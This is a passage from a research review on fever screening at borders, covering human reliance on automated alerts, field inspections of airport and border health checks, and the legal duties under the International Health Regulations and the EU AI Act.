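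Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity showed no reliable change, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that some studies with small effects were never published. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because they lacked the data.

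In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2 to 5% of the time. That is close to the 1.8% of flagged travellers who had a fever in the worked example, but far above the share who have Ebola. The game is more like screening for Ebola, because its players found common items but missed very rare ones. A nurse who regularly sees influenza and malaria in flagged travellers might likewise miss the one Ebola case, though no experiment has tested this.

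Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who answer "no" hundreds of times can develop a habit of pressing that key. In one experiment, observers caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An officer who waves a traveller on out of habit could also correct the mistake if the traveller is still in the hall.

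### Seeing the computer's verdict first

Automation bias is the more familiar worry about automated checks. In the standard review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute both automation bias and complacency, a failure to monitor a machine closely enough, largely to how people direct their attention. Passport control is a good place to test that explanation because officers at automatic gates see a computer's judgement of two faces and can also look at the faces themselves.

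Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled on screen as the same person, different people or unresolved. Most of the labels were correct. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels had drawn attention away from the faces.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that idea on 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The others rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the faces showed different people to "absolutely certain" that they showed the same person. One group saw the pairs without labels. The other two groups saw each pair labelled "same" or "different". One of these groups was told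 that a computer had made the judgments, and the other that a person had. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers in these two groups and "different" for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same | All pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
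| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion but had no clear effect on their ability to tell faces apart, which counts against the attention explanation. The computer's labels and the person's labels had almost identical effects, although 18% of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone and 8% said this of computers. The tendency may therefore come less from automation than from being given any answer first.

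The effect was moderate. The average rating moved by 0.39 of a step on the response scale, although Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step, which was true near the middle of the scale. Volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the pairs that had been wrongly labelled as the same person. They might do worse in real use, because an algorithm tends to wrongly match people who look alike, and humans also find those pairs hard to tell apart. The same problem arises when a second thermometer misreads the same warm foreheads as the camera.

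Passport officers make mistakes when matching faces to photographs. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test they did no better than students, and their accuracy was unrelated to experience or training.

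### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

Officials also choose which advice to follow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so the experiment found no automation bias. In a second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

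The same pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. The civil servants may therefore have been unusually alert to discrimination.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and adding an explanation made no difference. Officers like these could catch some of a system's mistakes, but they would also overrule correct recommendations they disagreed with.

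The largest of these experiments, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

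A third of the professionals received no advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" program that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told both advised groups which kind of program they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

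The professionals were as likely to follow one program as the other, so the warning apparently had little effect. They followed neither closely. Even when the program graded the first applicant two points above the second, they chose the first only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a program's advice, rather than automation bias. But the advice still changed the outcome. Professionals without advice favoured women, those with the fair program treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic program favoured men. Even if advice has only a small influence on each decision, it can have a large effect on a group when that influence is always in the same direction.

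The paper's figures also show that professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a program as without one. This doesn't fully support the paper's claim that people overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes more broadly that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise thinks that just adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because that person has too little control over the system.

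None of these experiments involved health alerts. If selective adherence occurs at borders, an officer might take an alert seriously for a traveller from a country associated with an outbreak but dismiss the same alert for a business traveller. Requiring a second reading after every alert would remove most of that discretion.

### Showing the reading instead of a red light

A camera that displays only a red light gives the same signal for a reading just above the threshold as for one two degrees above it. Showing the number and its margin of error could let an officer tell them apart, but experiments on similar changes are discouraging. *The message matters* tested computer messages on breast X-rays and found that saying a cancer was "likely" instead of "present" had no clear effect on how many cancers people missed. The explanations given to the Dutch police made no difference either, and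 the professionals in the Commission's experiment were also shown how much each characteristic had contributed to a grade.

A change of wording is a weak test, however, because the word "likely" doesn't show how likely, whereas an officer who sees a temperature can tell how far it is from normal. The temperature could also mislead the officer if the camera shifts readings towards normal, as several of the terminals sold in 2020 did.

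In the same study, people missed more cancers when the computer advised against calling the patient back than when it advised calling them back. A green light at a gate is a similar all-clear. The study did not compare an all-clear with a blank screen, so it can't show whether removing the green light would make officers more watchful.

### Judging before seeing the alert

The Maryland volunteers might have resisted the labels better if they had first written down their own answers. The best evidence for this approach also comes from breast X-rays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared ways of presenting a computer's marks. When the marks appeared automatically, people found most of the marked cancers but relied on the marks too much and missed cancers elsewhere. In a "confirm" mode, where the computer served as a check on the person's own search,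 they missed fewer cancers and gave no more false alarms. They missed 21% of cancers in this mode and 32% in an interactive mode. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

This remedy is of limited use for the camera's alert itself, because an officer can't judge a temperature by eye. It suits the secondary check better. A nurse could take an ear reading, ask about symptoms and record both before seeing the camera's number. The main objection is the time this takes.

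### Test cases and feedback

Supervisors can make targets seem more common by inserting some of their own. In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they got feedback after each answer. This also increased false alarms, as expected when people lower their criterion for reporting a target. The professional baggage screeners improved after their fourth set of X-rays, which supports the same method.

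Test cases may be a poor use of staff time, though. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting them did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which studies another version of the method, calls the low-prevalence effect "particularly stubborn". A port could still use test cases to measure performance, even if they don't improve it. Sending colleagues through screening with a warm pack on the forehead would show how often staff respond to an alert.

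Feedback can make people miss more targets. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted their criterion further when they learned the correct answer after every trial, presumably because nearly every answer reminded them that targets were rare. Summaries after a block of trials had no clear effect, but all six results came from one publication. Without any feedback, people sorting single items sometimes start counting milder examples as targets instead. Staff who never hear what happened to the people they referred might therefore begin to refer travellers who look only slightly unwell.

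Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment with breast X-rays in which feedback that exaggerated misses made people call too many images suspicious. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports fewer misses with such feedback. To use this method, an employer would have to deceive its staff, who would probably stop believing the figures once they found out. Telling them about real missed cases is more defensible, though border staff would hear of only some of these cases.

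### Rotating and selecting staff

*Face matching in a long task* found that people became less accurate as they went on matching faces, even when they were made to rest or move to a different desk. However, the same people returned to the same task. Many employers rotate staff to keep them alert, and a rota that replaced a tired screener with a rested colleague, or moved the screener to different work for the day, might do better.

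Choosing the right people may matter more. White and colleagues found that passport officers differed greatly in how accurately they matched faces, and some were highly accurate. Length of service did not predict accuracy, so a manager would have to test staff to find the good ones. Someone who excels at matching faces may have no special talent for noticing illness.

### How much applies to a temperature alert

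A temperature alert is easier to verify than most alerts in these experiments. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is hard to show that a recommendation improperly influenced someone when people disagree about the right outcome, as they often do in hiring. An ear thermometer shows fairly clearly, within seconds, whether a traveller has a fever. If staff take that reading after every alert, complying with alerts becomes routine and automation bias has little chance to affect the result.

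That advantage ends with the second reading. Someone still has to decide whether a feverish traveller has malaria or Ebola, or whether a traveller with a normal temperature has told the truth about their contacts. These decisions are more like those in the experiments, but harder in some respects, because the disease is rarer than almost any laboratory target, a shift lasts longer than a typical experiment, and other passengers are waiting.

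The quick recheck also does nothing about reliance, because only travellers who trigger an alert are rechecked. The breast X-ray results are a reasonable warning about reliance, but the task was too different for their miss rates to predict an airport's. A port could get its own figures by having staff look at a random sample of travellers and record, before seeing the camera's result, whether each one looks ill. Compliance is simpler to measure, because a port only needs to compare the number of alerts in the camera's log with the number of second readings staff took.

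## What officers do at real checkpoints

No airport appears to have published that comparison of alerts with second readings. The evidence on how staff behave at working checkpoints comes from short visits, interviews and inspections. The most detailed evidence is about malaria tests and passport gates, not thermal cameras.

### Exit screening at Kinshasa and Entebbe

From 15 to 21 June 2026, an ECDC-led team that included experts from two EU countries checked exit screening at N'djili airport in Kinshasa and Entebbe airport in Uganda against WHO guidance. ECDC calls the findings a snapshot. The national authorities gave the team access, so staff presumably knew about the visit and may have taken more care than usual.

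| | N'djili, Kinshasa | Entebbe |
|---|---|---|
| First temperature check | Fixed cameras and individual readings by staff | Fixed camera |
| Health declaration | Digital or paper | Digital |
| Place for secondary checks | Medical offices in the terminal and near the tarmac | A space near the first station |
| Isolation | Separate building next to the airport | Nearby hospital |
| Ambulances on site | Two | One |

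Doctors on site oversee the screening at both airports, so a screener can pass a doubtful case to someone qualified to decide. ECDC found recently trained staff, a clear route from the first check to isolation, and prompt reporting of suspected cases to the central authorities. It concluded that both systems were working effectively.

The team based that conclusion on the staff, rooms and procedures it saw, not on how many sick travellers the airports caught. ECDC published no temperature thresholds, staff numbers or counts of alerts and referrals. It also did not say who watched the camera screens or how often an alert led to a second reading. Four months later, Kenya and Nigeria each found an Ebola patient who had passed through Entebbe.

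Some of the weaknesses ECDC found would make a screener's job harder. Relatives and luggage porters enter both airports alongside passengers but do not have to submit a declaration, so staff must work out who is travelling before they know whether a missing form matters. N'djili needed a smoother flow of passengers through the checks. Mixing paper and digital declarations also put at risk the data health authorities need to follow up travellers.

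ECDC wanted secondary checks to stay short, because long ones discourage travellers from cooperating. But if each of the short interviews it recommended took 30 seconds, interviewing 300 passengers would add two and a half hours of staff time, so an airport would need more screeners or have a longer queue.

According to WHO, 265 people work on screening and related tasks in Uganda, or only about seven for each of the 38 priority sites. The authorities have trained about 560 people, including cargo handlers and customs and immigration officials. The health ministry and its partners assessed the screening four times in May and June. A manager at the International Organization for Migration said these assessments had identified operational gaps, but WHO's account does not list the gaps.

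### When staff have no written procedure

*Exploring barriers and facilitators in implementation fidelity of malaria screening intervention* (Rijal, Murhandarwati and colleagues, 2025) gives a much less flattering picture of three health desks on Nepal's border with India. Staff there used rapid kits to test migrants for malaria, so the study does not concern automated alerts. Between December 2022 and February 2023, the researchers used a checklist based on the official procedure to observe the staff. They also interviewed 15 migrants and 26 health workers, officials, police officers and aid workers.

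None of the desks had a printed copy of the procedure, although there were some posters about malaria testing. Staff did not write patients' names on the test cassettes, so they could mix up results. They also did not wait the 15 to 20 minutes a result takes, so they could miss an infection. Staff said they took temperatures only when someone arrived with a fever, and the researchers never saw them do so.

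Staff also disagreed about whom to test. Some relied on travel history, while others tested only people with symptoms who had spent a long time in India. Police officers decided whom to send to the desk and let many Indian day visitors pass. Pilgrims were exempt, and some Nepalis without luggage got through because they seemed to have come from nearby.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the omissions. One health worker had received no training in six months and had learned by watching colleagues. Some staff had waited six months for their pay. Health workers said test kits ran out, but federal officials said there were fewer suspected cases. Many migrants arrived in the evening, when the desks were closed. A provincial official admitted visiting only once every six to eight weeks.

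Travellers had their own reasons for avoiding the desk. The check took about half an hour, and people were tired and hungry after a long journey. Drivers often took travellers' luggage ahead to the bus park, and some migrants feared that the drivers would steal it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people reportedly took fever reducers two or three hours before crossing so that staff would not hold them for testing. Two of the desks had a tunnel that led people past the staff, which made those desks harder to avoid.

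The desks recorded about 53,000 malaria tests, although the paper is inconsistent about whether these cover 10 months or 22. Official crossings in the two provinces found only 10 cases in 22 months. Nobody counted the migrants who arrived, so Rijal and colleagues could not calculate what share the desks tested.

The study covered three of the 13 desks on that border, chosen for their heavy traffic. Quieter desks may do better. A thermal camera would remove some of the inconsistency, because it measures everyone who walks past. However, labelling, waiting, explaining and recording all come after a person is selected for a check, and people still handle those steps at a fever checkpoint.

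### Which jobs go to private contractors

The staff at the Nepalese desks worked for several employers, and many countries divided border health work between public bodies and private firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight countries from August 2020 to June 2022. It covered laboratory and rapid tests but not temperature screening. Its evidence comes mainly from official documents and news reports, so it shows who was responsible for each task better than how well people did it.

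All eight countries left pre-departure testing to private firms, and travellers paid for it. Testing after arrival varied much more. The table shows the main arrangements up to October 2021.

| Country | Who tested arriving travellers | Who paid | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Public clinics | Government | Needed a lot of staff and organisation |
| Australia | Public service, with some private laboratories | Government | Complaints about travellers' loss of freedom |
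| Ireland | Public clinics | Government | Perhaps only 35% of travellers complied |
| Spain | Public staff at airports | Government | — |
| Canada | Private firms | Government | 17% of results came after the 14-day quarantine |
| Germany | Mostly private test centres | Government at first, later travellers | Authorities struggled to control quality |
| England and Northern Ireland | Mostly private firms | Travellers | Misleading prices and late results |
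| Scotland and Wales | National Health Service, through a private booking company | Travellers | — |
| South Africa | Airport test sites; accounts of the provider differ | Travellers | — |

Public officials sometimes still decided whom to test. In Spain, for example, border authorities looked travellers over for symptoms and sent those who seemed ill, or who lacked the right documents, for a free test. In Canada, private firms supervised travellers by video as they swabbed themselves at home, and some of the supervisors were unqualified.

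Bates and colleagues found that governments that handed tasks to private firms had to spend more effort accrediting and monitoring those firms. If a private laboratory has the result, somebody also has to connect it to the public officer's referral before the officer can learn whether the referral was right.

Officers can depend heavily on another organisation's staff, as a dispute at Heathrow showed. The airport used to provide hosts who directed passengers to the automatic passport gates, but withdrew them in September 2020 to save money. Passengers carrying babies then entered gates they should not have used, and Border Force closed the gates in Terminal 2 on 13 September. The gates reopened two days later, after the airport put four or five of its own employees in the arrivals hall.

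### Watching passport gates

These gates compare a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip and search official watchlists. They check identity and permission to enter, but apart from the COVID-19 form checks described earlier, they don't check health. Still, the officers who supervise them have a similar job to a screener beside a thermal camera, because in both cases the machine passes most people and officers deal with the rest.

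David Neal, then the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined officers' work at ePassport gates twice. For *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022), his team interviewed staff at five airports, mostly by video because of pandemic restrictions. For *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), inspectors watched officers at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted on one day each in May 2023.

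Border Force gives its officers three jobs at the gates. A monitoring officer watches live video of the gates. A roving officer looks for vulnerable or suspicious people in the queue, and a referrals officer deals with anyone the gates reject. In 2017, after automating some of the decisions, Border Force raised the maximum number of gates per monitoring officer from 5 to 10. Training for the monitoring job typically lasted about an hour.

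Border Force recommends that officers switch tasks after 30 minutes of monitoring and sets a limit of one hour. In the first inspection, some officers reported monitoring for two or three hours. One said it was hard to concentrate after two hours, while another felt effective after three or four. The Home Office accepted a recommendation to enforce the limit, reissued its instructions and considered the matter closed by May 2023. That month, inspectors saw officers at Stansted monitor for an hour and three-quarters, and an officer at Luton reported nearly two hours. The relief officer at Luton was often busy elsewhere.

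Border Force knew of 60 cases since 2018 in which a gate had let someone through by mistake, mostly because of a fault in the gate. People missed rare errors like these in the laboratory experiments. But inspectors saw one monitoring officer respond quickly when the exit doors of a gate stuck open. The officer ran over, stopped the passenger and checked that the system had cleared them. This may have prevented a mistake, but it went against Border Force guidance, which tells monitoring officers not to leave their desks.

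Crowds affected the roving officers most. Border Force recommends at least two roving officers when more than 10 gates are open, but inspectors saw only one at each airport, including Stansted, where 30 gates were open. At Luton, roving officers spent time opening barriers and answering passengers' questions. At Heathrow, one officer spoke to no passengers in the 20 minutes that inspectors watched, and thought that spotting unaccompanied children was the monitoring officer's job.

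*The many lives of border automation* draws on fieldwork from 2014 to 2016 with customs officers, immigration officers and airport managers. It treats the idea that automated borders are free of human guards' prejudices and irritations as a fantasy, and examines how far that idea shapes daily work. The inspections give some reason to doubt how automatic these borders are. For example, to get 35 schoolchildren and two teachers through the gates, a roving officer had to warn the monitoring officer and arrange for the children to pass with their teachers.

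### Alerts from out-of-date records

Better records would have prevented many referrals at Luton and Stansted airports. Some EU citizens had been refused permission to live in the UK but succeeded with a later application. The automated gates still rejected them because the Home Office had not removed the old refusal. Each had to see an officer, who often held them briefly while making enquiries. Stansted needed six officers to handle referrals during the inspection.

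A second reading can correct a thermal camera's mistake, but these officers could not correct the record that caused the alert, so the same traveller could trigger it again on the next trip. In the ArriveCAN fault, too, an officer's correct assessment did not change the stored value.

Officers also need to reach someone who can help. At Heathrow, a referrals officer without a radio or desk telephone had to leave the desk to deal with a watchlist alert. A colleague called the control room on his own mobile phone. A manager arrived eight minutes later and asked whether anybody had called. Staff at Luton had radios and could contact each other at once.

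The two inspections produced conflicting evidence about how officers check rejected travellers. In the interviews, referrals officers said they regularly used a facial recognition camera at their desks to detect impostors. In May 2023, inspectors did not see anyone use one at any of the three airports. Neal suggests that this may be because so many referrals came from old records, and a face comparison cannot resolve those cases. It is also possible that officers had described what they were supposed to do.

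Official figures can also be misleading. One officer said the gates were out of order about 30% of the time, but central data showed them as available more than 99% of the time. The officer may have exaggerated, or the central system may have counted gates as available when passengers could not use them. Observation would help settle such disagreements, but a one-day visit is too short to measure reliability.

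In its *Response to the re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024), the Home Office fully accepted five of Neal's six recommendations and partly accepted the other. It said managers already had to confirm that trained roving officers were in place, and it would continue its spot checks. Neal had found that this kind of checking failed to enforce the one-hour limit, so acceptance alone is weak evidence that practice has changed.

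### Choosing what to do after an alert

After a temperature alert, an officer can repeat the reading, let the traveller cool down, ask questions, refer the traveller or let them go. None of these field studies measures how often staff choose each option, but the conditions the studies describe and the accuracy figures used earlier suggest what influences the choice.

The quickest check is to repeat the reading, as the official at Dulles did with the nervous reporter. The result depends on how many normal readings are needed to cancel a high one. Suppose officers recheck the travelers flagged by the camera that gave 9 correct alerts and 500 false ones, using a second thermometer with 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and errors that are independent from one reading to the next.

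| Rule for releasing a flagged traveller | Travellers with a fever released, of 9 | Travellers without a fever referred, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One normal reading | 0.9 | 25 |
| Two normal readings in a row | 0.09 | 49 |

An officer who repeats a measurement until the result is normal will eventually release almost everyone. A written rule that fixes the number of readings prevents this and protects officers from pressure by travellers who demand another.

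Cooling down takes longer (15 minutes in the Maryland study) and needs space. The camera in the example would produce about 15 alerts for a flight of 300 passengers, so the checkpoint might need room for 15 people to wait, far enough apart that one infectious person would not endanger the others. Entebbe was still planning to improve isolation and privacy in its secondary area. A departing traveller who waits may also miss a flight.

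Questions can help screeners identify the travellers who need attention. One health worker in Nepal said travel histories helped find six malaria cases at a single crossing. But ECDC pointed out that screeners need clear instructions on which answers matter. For example, a traveller who reports attending an Ebola patient's funeral should be handled differently from one who reports a headache.

Whether an officer refers a traveller probably depends a great deal on how far away the doctor is. At N'djili, a doctor in the terminal can examine a traveller within minutes and send them back to check-in. At a remote crossing, the traveller may have to go by ambulance, leaving the staff short of a vehicle and a colleague. Referral rules can also change for reasons unrelated to the traveller, as they did in the US COVID-19 programme when case definitions and test supplies changed.

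Long queues encourage officers to release travellers. In Nepal, a health worker said that the constant rush made it impossible to follow the protocol properly. Fear of blame may make officers more reluctant to release people. If an officer releases a traveller who turns out to have Ebola, investigators can find out who was on duty, but sending a healthy person to hospital seldom causes a scandal. The field studies offer no direct evidence about this fear. If it works as it does in other jobs, it should be strongest where the rules are vague, because an officer who has followed a clear rule can cite it in their defence.

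Fatigue, long queues and false alarms could easily outweigh automation bias. A tired screener with 200 people to check has more reason to ignore a camera's alert than to trust it too much, particularly if the last 50 alerts were false.

### What checkpoints rarely record

To find out how officers use alerts, a supervisor needs to know when officers override the system. They could do so by releasing a flagged traveller without the required second reading, or by referring someone the camera had passed. ECDC's published findings contain no counts of either. An airport that records only referrals cannot distinguish an officer who checks every alert carefully from one who ignores most of them.

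Until 2021, managers of the UK's passport gates received a breakdown of why the gates had rejected people, such as a failed face match or an unreadable passport. A new computer system still showed the reason to the referrals officer, but managers received only the total numbers of passengers and referrals. They could no longer tell whether a rise in referrals came from faulty gates, old records or passengers using the gates wrongly. Incident logs could not replace the breakdown. When Neal's team asked five airports for their logs in the first inspection, some were incomplete, and even the best recorded few outcomes.

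Weak records are a problem for more serious decisions too. ICIBI's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026) notes that earlier inspections had raised concerns about the quality of record-keeping when officers refuse people entry. If officers do not always document a refusal well, they are unlikely to write much about a traveller they stopped for two minutes and released.

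The outcomes of released travellers are even harder to collect, because most of them leave the area and many leave the country. Health departments would have to match later diagnoses with lists of travellers, as Colorado did. That work would be far more useful if checkpoints stored the first reading, the second reading, the decision and the reason for it, because investigators who found a missed case would then know whether the camera had raised no alert or an officer had released the traveller after one.

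## Who is accountable: legal duties and regulators' findings

Few laws require a checkpoint to store both readings, the decision, and the reason for it. Responsibility is split between several bodies of law. International health law limits what a state may do to a traveller, data-protection law covers the reading, AI and product law cover the device, and national quarantine law determines who may detain someone.

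### What the International Health Regulations allow

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are WHO's binding rules on how states deal with disease that crosses borders. The present text dates from 2005. WHO's members adopted amendments in 2024, which took effect in September 2025 but left the rules on examining travellers largely unchanged. The United States rejected those amendments and has given notice that it is leaving WHO, so it is debatable how far the Regulations still bind the country.

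Article 23 of the International Health Regulations lets a state ask any traveller where they have been and where they are going. The state can also require a non-invasive medical examination, which must be the least intrusive one that would achieve the public health aim. The Regulations class thermal imaging as non-invasive, along with ear, mouth and skin thermometers, so an officer can screen a traveller with a thermal camera without any grounds for suspicion. Additional health measures require evidence of a public health risk, and the officer has to judge each case separately.

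Travellers must give express and informed consent before any medical examination or health measure. A camera that scans everyone who walks through a door fits this rule badly, since walking past a sign is hardly express consent. Travellers can refuse, but the state may then deny them entry. Officials may compel an examination, quarantine or isolation only if there is evidence of an imminent public health risk and national law allows it. A single camera alert is weak evidence of such a risk. In the first worked example, fewer than 2% of alerts correctly identified a fever, let alone a dangerous infection.

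Article 32 requires staff to be courteous, take account of gender and religion, and minimise distress. Anyone in quarantine or isolation should get food, water, medical care and a way to communicate, if possible in a language they understand. Under Article 40, the state generally can't charge travellers for an examination to establish their health, or for isolation it has imposed. Article 45 requires states to keep health data confidential, accurate and relevant, and to delete it once they no longer need it.

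States may go beyond WHO's advice if they meet the conditions in Article 43. Any additional measure must be based on scientific evidence and WHO's guidance, and must not be more restrictive or intrusive than a reasonably available alternative that protects people equally well. If the measure significantly interferes with international traffic, the state must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. Significant interference generally means refusing travellers entry or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours.

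Under that definition, a government can stop thousands of healthy people for ten minutes each without having to justify itself to WHO. WHO can ask a state to reconsider a measure, and another state can ask for consultations, but the Regulations provide no court where a traveller can bring a complaint.

### The 2026 dispute over entry screening

WHO's advice to countries far from the Ebola outbreak changed over the year. On 17 May, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) advised that passengers returning from areas at risk did not need entry screening outside the affected region. WHO's office for the Americas, PAHO (2026), repeated this to its member states. The formal recommendations five days later, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), left the sentence out. WHO's *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary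 recommendations* (2026) then gave more practical guidance to countries without a land border with the affected areas. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) said that by November the DRC had reported more than 12,000 cases and WHO wanted other countries to look for travellers who might have been exposed.

| Date (2026) | WHO's advice to countries outside the region |
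|---|---|
| 17 May | Entry screening not needed; no border closures or travel restrictions |
| 22 May | Be ready to detect and assess arrivals with an unexplained fever; tell arrivals what to do if they fall ill within 21 days; refusing entry not recommended |
| 26 May | Prepare plans, train staff and use traveller health forms where appropriate |
| 25 November | Take targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who may have been exposed |

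The United States began screening its returning citizens within days of the first statement. That went beyond WHO's May advice but is close to its November advice. None of these texts is binding, but under Article 43 a state must take WHO's advice into account when it chooses a stricter measure.

WHO gave no reason in its May statement for calling entry screening unnecessary. It argued against border closures and travel restrictions, which it said come from fear, push people towards unmonitored crossings and hamper the emergency response. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, added in November that blanket restrictions can discourage countries from reporting outbreaks openly, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *Ebola kills 70% of infected under-five children, WHO raises alarm*. These objections are much weaker against a ten-minute interview at Dulles. A better objection to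 that interview, covered in the earlier sections, is that most infected travellers have no fever when they land and most fevers have another cause.

The American system depends on follow-up after travellers leave the airport. Under CDC's *Interim Guidance for Public Health Assessment and Management of Travelers* (2026), federal staff make a first assessment and send it, with the traveller's contact details, to the health department at the traveller's destination. That department should contact the traveller within about 24 hours. For the rest of the 21 days, it should check in person, twice a day, on anyone who has been in the DRC. For people from Uganda or South Sudan, further check-ins are optional.

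The central question under Article 43 is whether a form and a text message could achieve the same as screening with less intrusion. In the US COVID-19 programme, details that staff collected by hand were far more complete than those from airlines. This is some evidence for meeting travellers in person, but not for taking their temperature.

The case for screening arrivals from Uganda was weaker in August. CDC's guidance then listed no area of concern there and said that more than 42 days had passed since Uganda isolated its last patient. South Sudan had no listed area of concern either, but CDC included it because of heavy traffic across its border with the DRC. Two months later, Kenya and Nigeria found patients who had passed through Entebbe, which suggests that CDC was right to consider airport connections.

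The entry bans are harder to reconcile with the Regulations. In May, WHO recommended against refusing entry, and a 21-day wait is a delay of more than 24 hours. The Regulations also require states to apply health measures without discrimination, but the bans treat people with the same exposure differently. A US citizen who has visited Uganda is screened at the airport, while a permanent resident who made the same trip has to stay away for 21 days. Citizenship has no bearing on infection, though it does limit the government's power to keep someone out.

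### Is a thermal camera an AI system?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. One entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess risks, explicitly including health risks, posed by people who intend to enter or have entered a member state. An airport company's cameras would be covered if it had installed them for this use at the health ministry's request, but might not be if it had installed them purely for its own purposes.

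All this applies only if the device is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing and very simple statistical predictions, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

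| Device or program | Probably an AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that gives an alert at 37.5 °C anywhere in the image | No | People wrote the formula and the threshold |
| Camera whose threshold follows the average of recent passengers, as in Cairns | Probably not | Simple arithmetic on past readings |
| Camera that uses a trained network to find the face | Yes, at least in part | The network learned from examples |
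| Program that predicts core temperature from a thermal image | Yes | It infers the result from training data |
| Mask detector | Yes | A trained classifier |
| App that checks a certificate's signature and date | No | Fixed rules |

The third row is likely to cause the most argument. A manufacturer could argue that the trained network only finds the face and that an ordinary formula does the assessment. The Act has an exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task and don't materially influence a decision. But an alert that determines who gets a second check is hard to describe that way, and buyers use the network and the formula together as one product.

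It is unclear whether mask detectors fall under the listed use, because a bare face breaks a rule without showing that the person is ill. A certificate app like ArriveCAN, which sent thousands of mistaken quarantine notices because of an ordinary programming fault, would probably not count as AI in the EU, and neither would a badly calibrated camera with a fixed threshold. This is a gap in the law, because the definition depends on how a program works, which is a poor guide to how much harm its errors can do.

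### What the AI Act will require at the border

The high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess health risks at borders, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, so cameras bought for this year's outbreak could run for almost four more years before the duties apply to them.

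The manufacturer, which the Act calls the provider, must test the system, manage its risks and state its accuracy in the instructions. The makers of seven terminals did not disclose that readings moved towards normal, and they would have trouble meeting that last duty.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For a fever camera, this seems to require at least a visible temperature, a stated margin of error and a way to release a flagged traveller.

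The authority using the system, called the deployer, must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer without a second thermometer, or without permission to release anyone, would lack the necessary support or authority. The deployer must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and tell travellers that it is being used on them.

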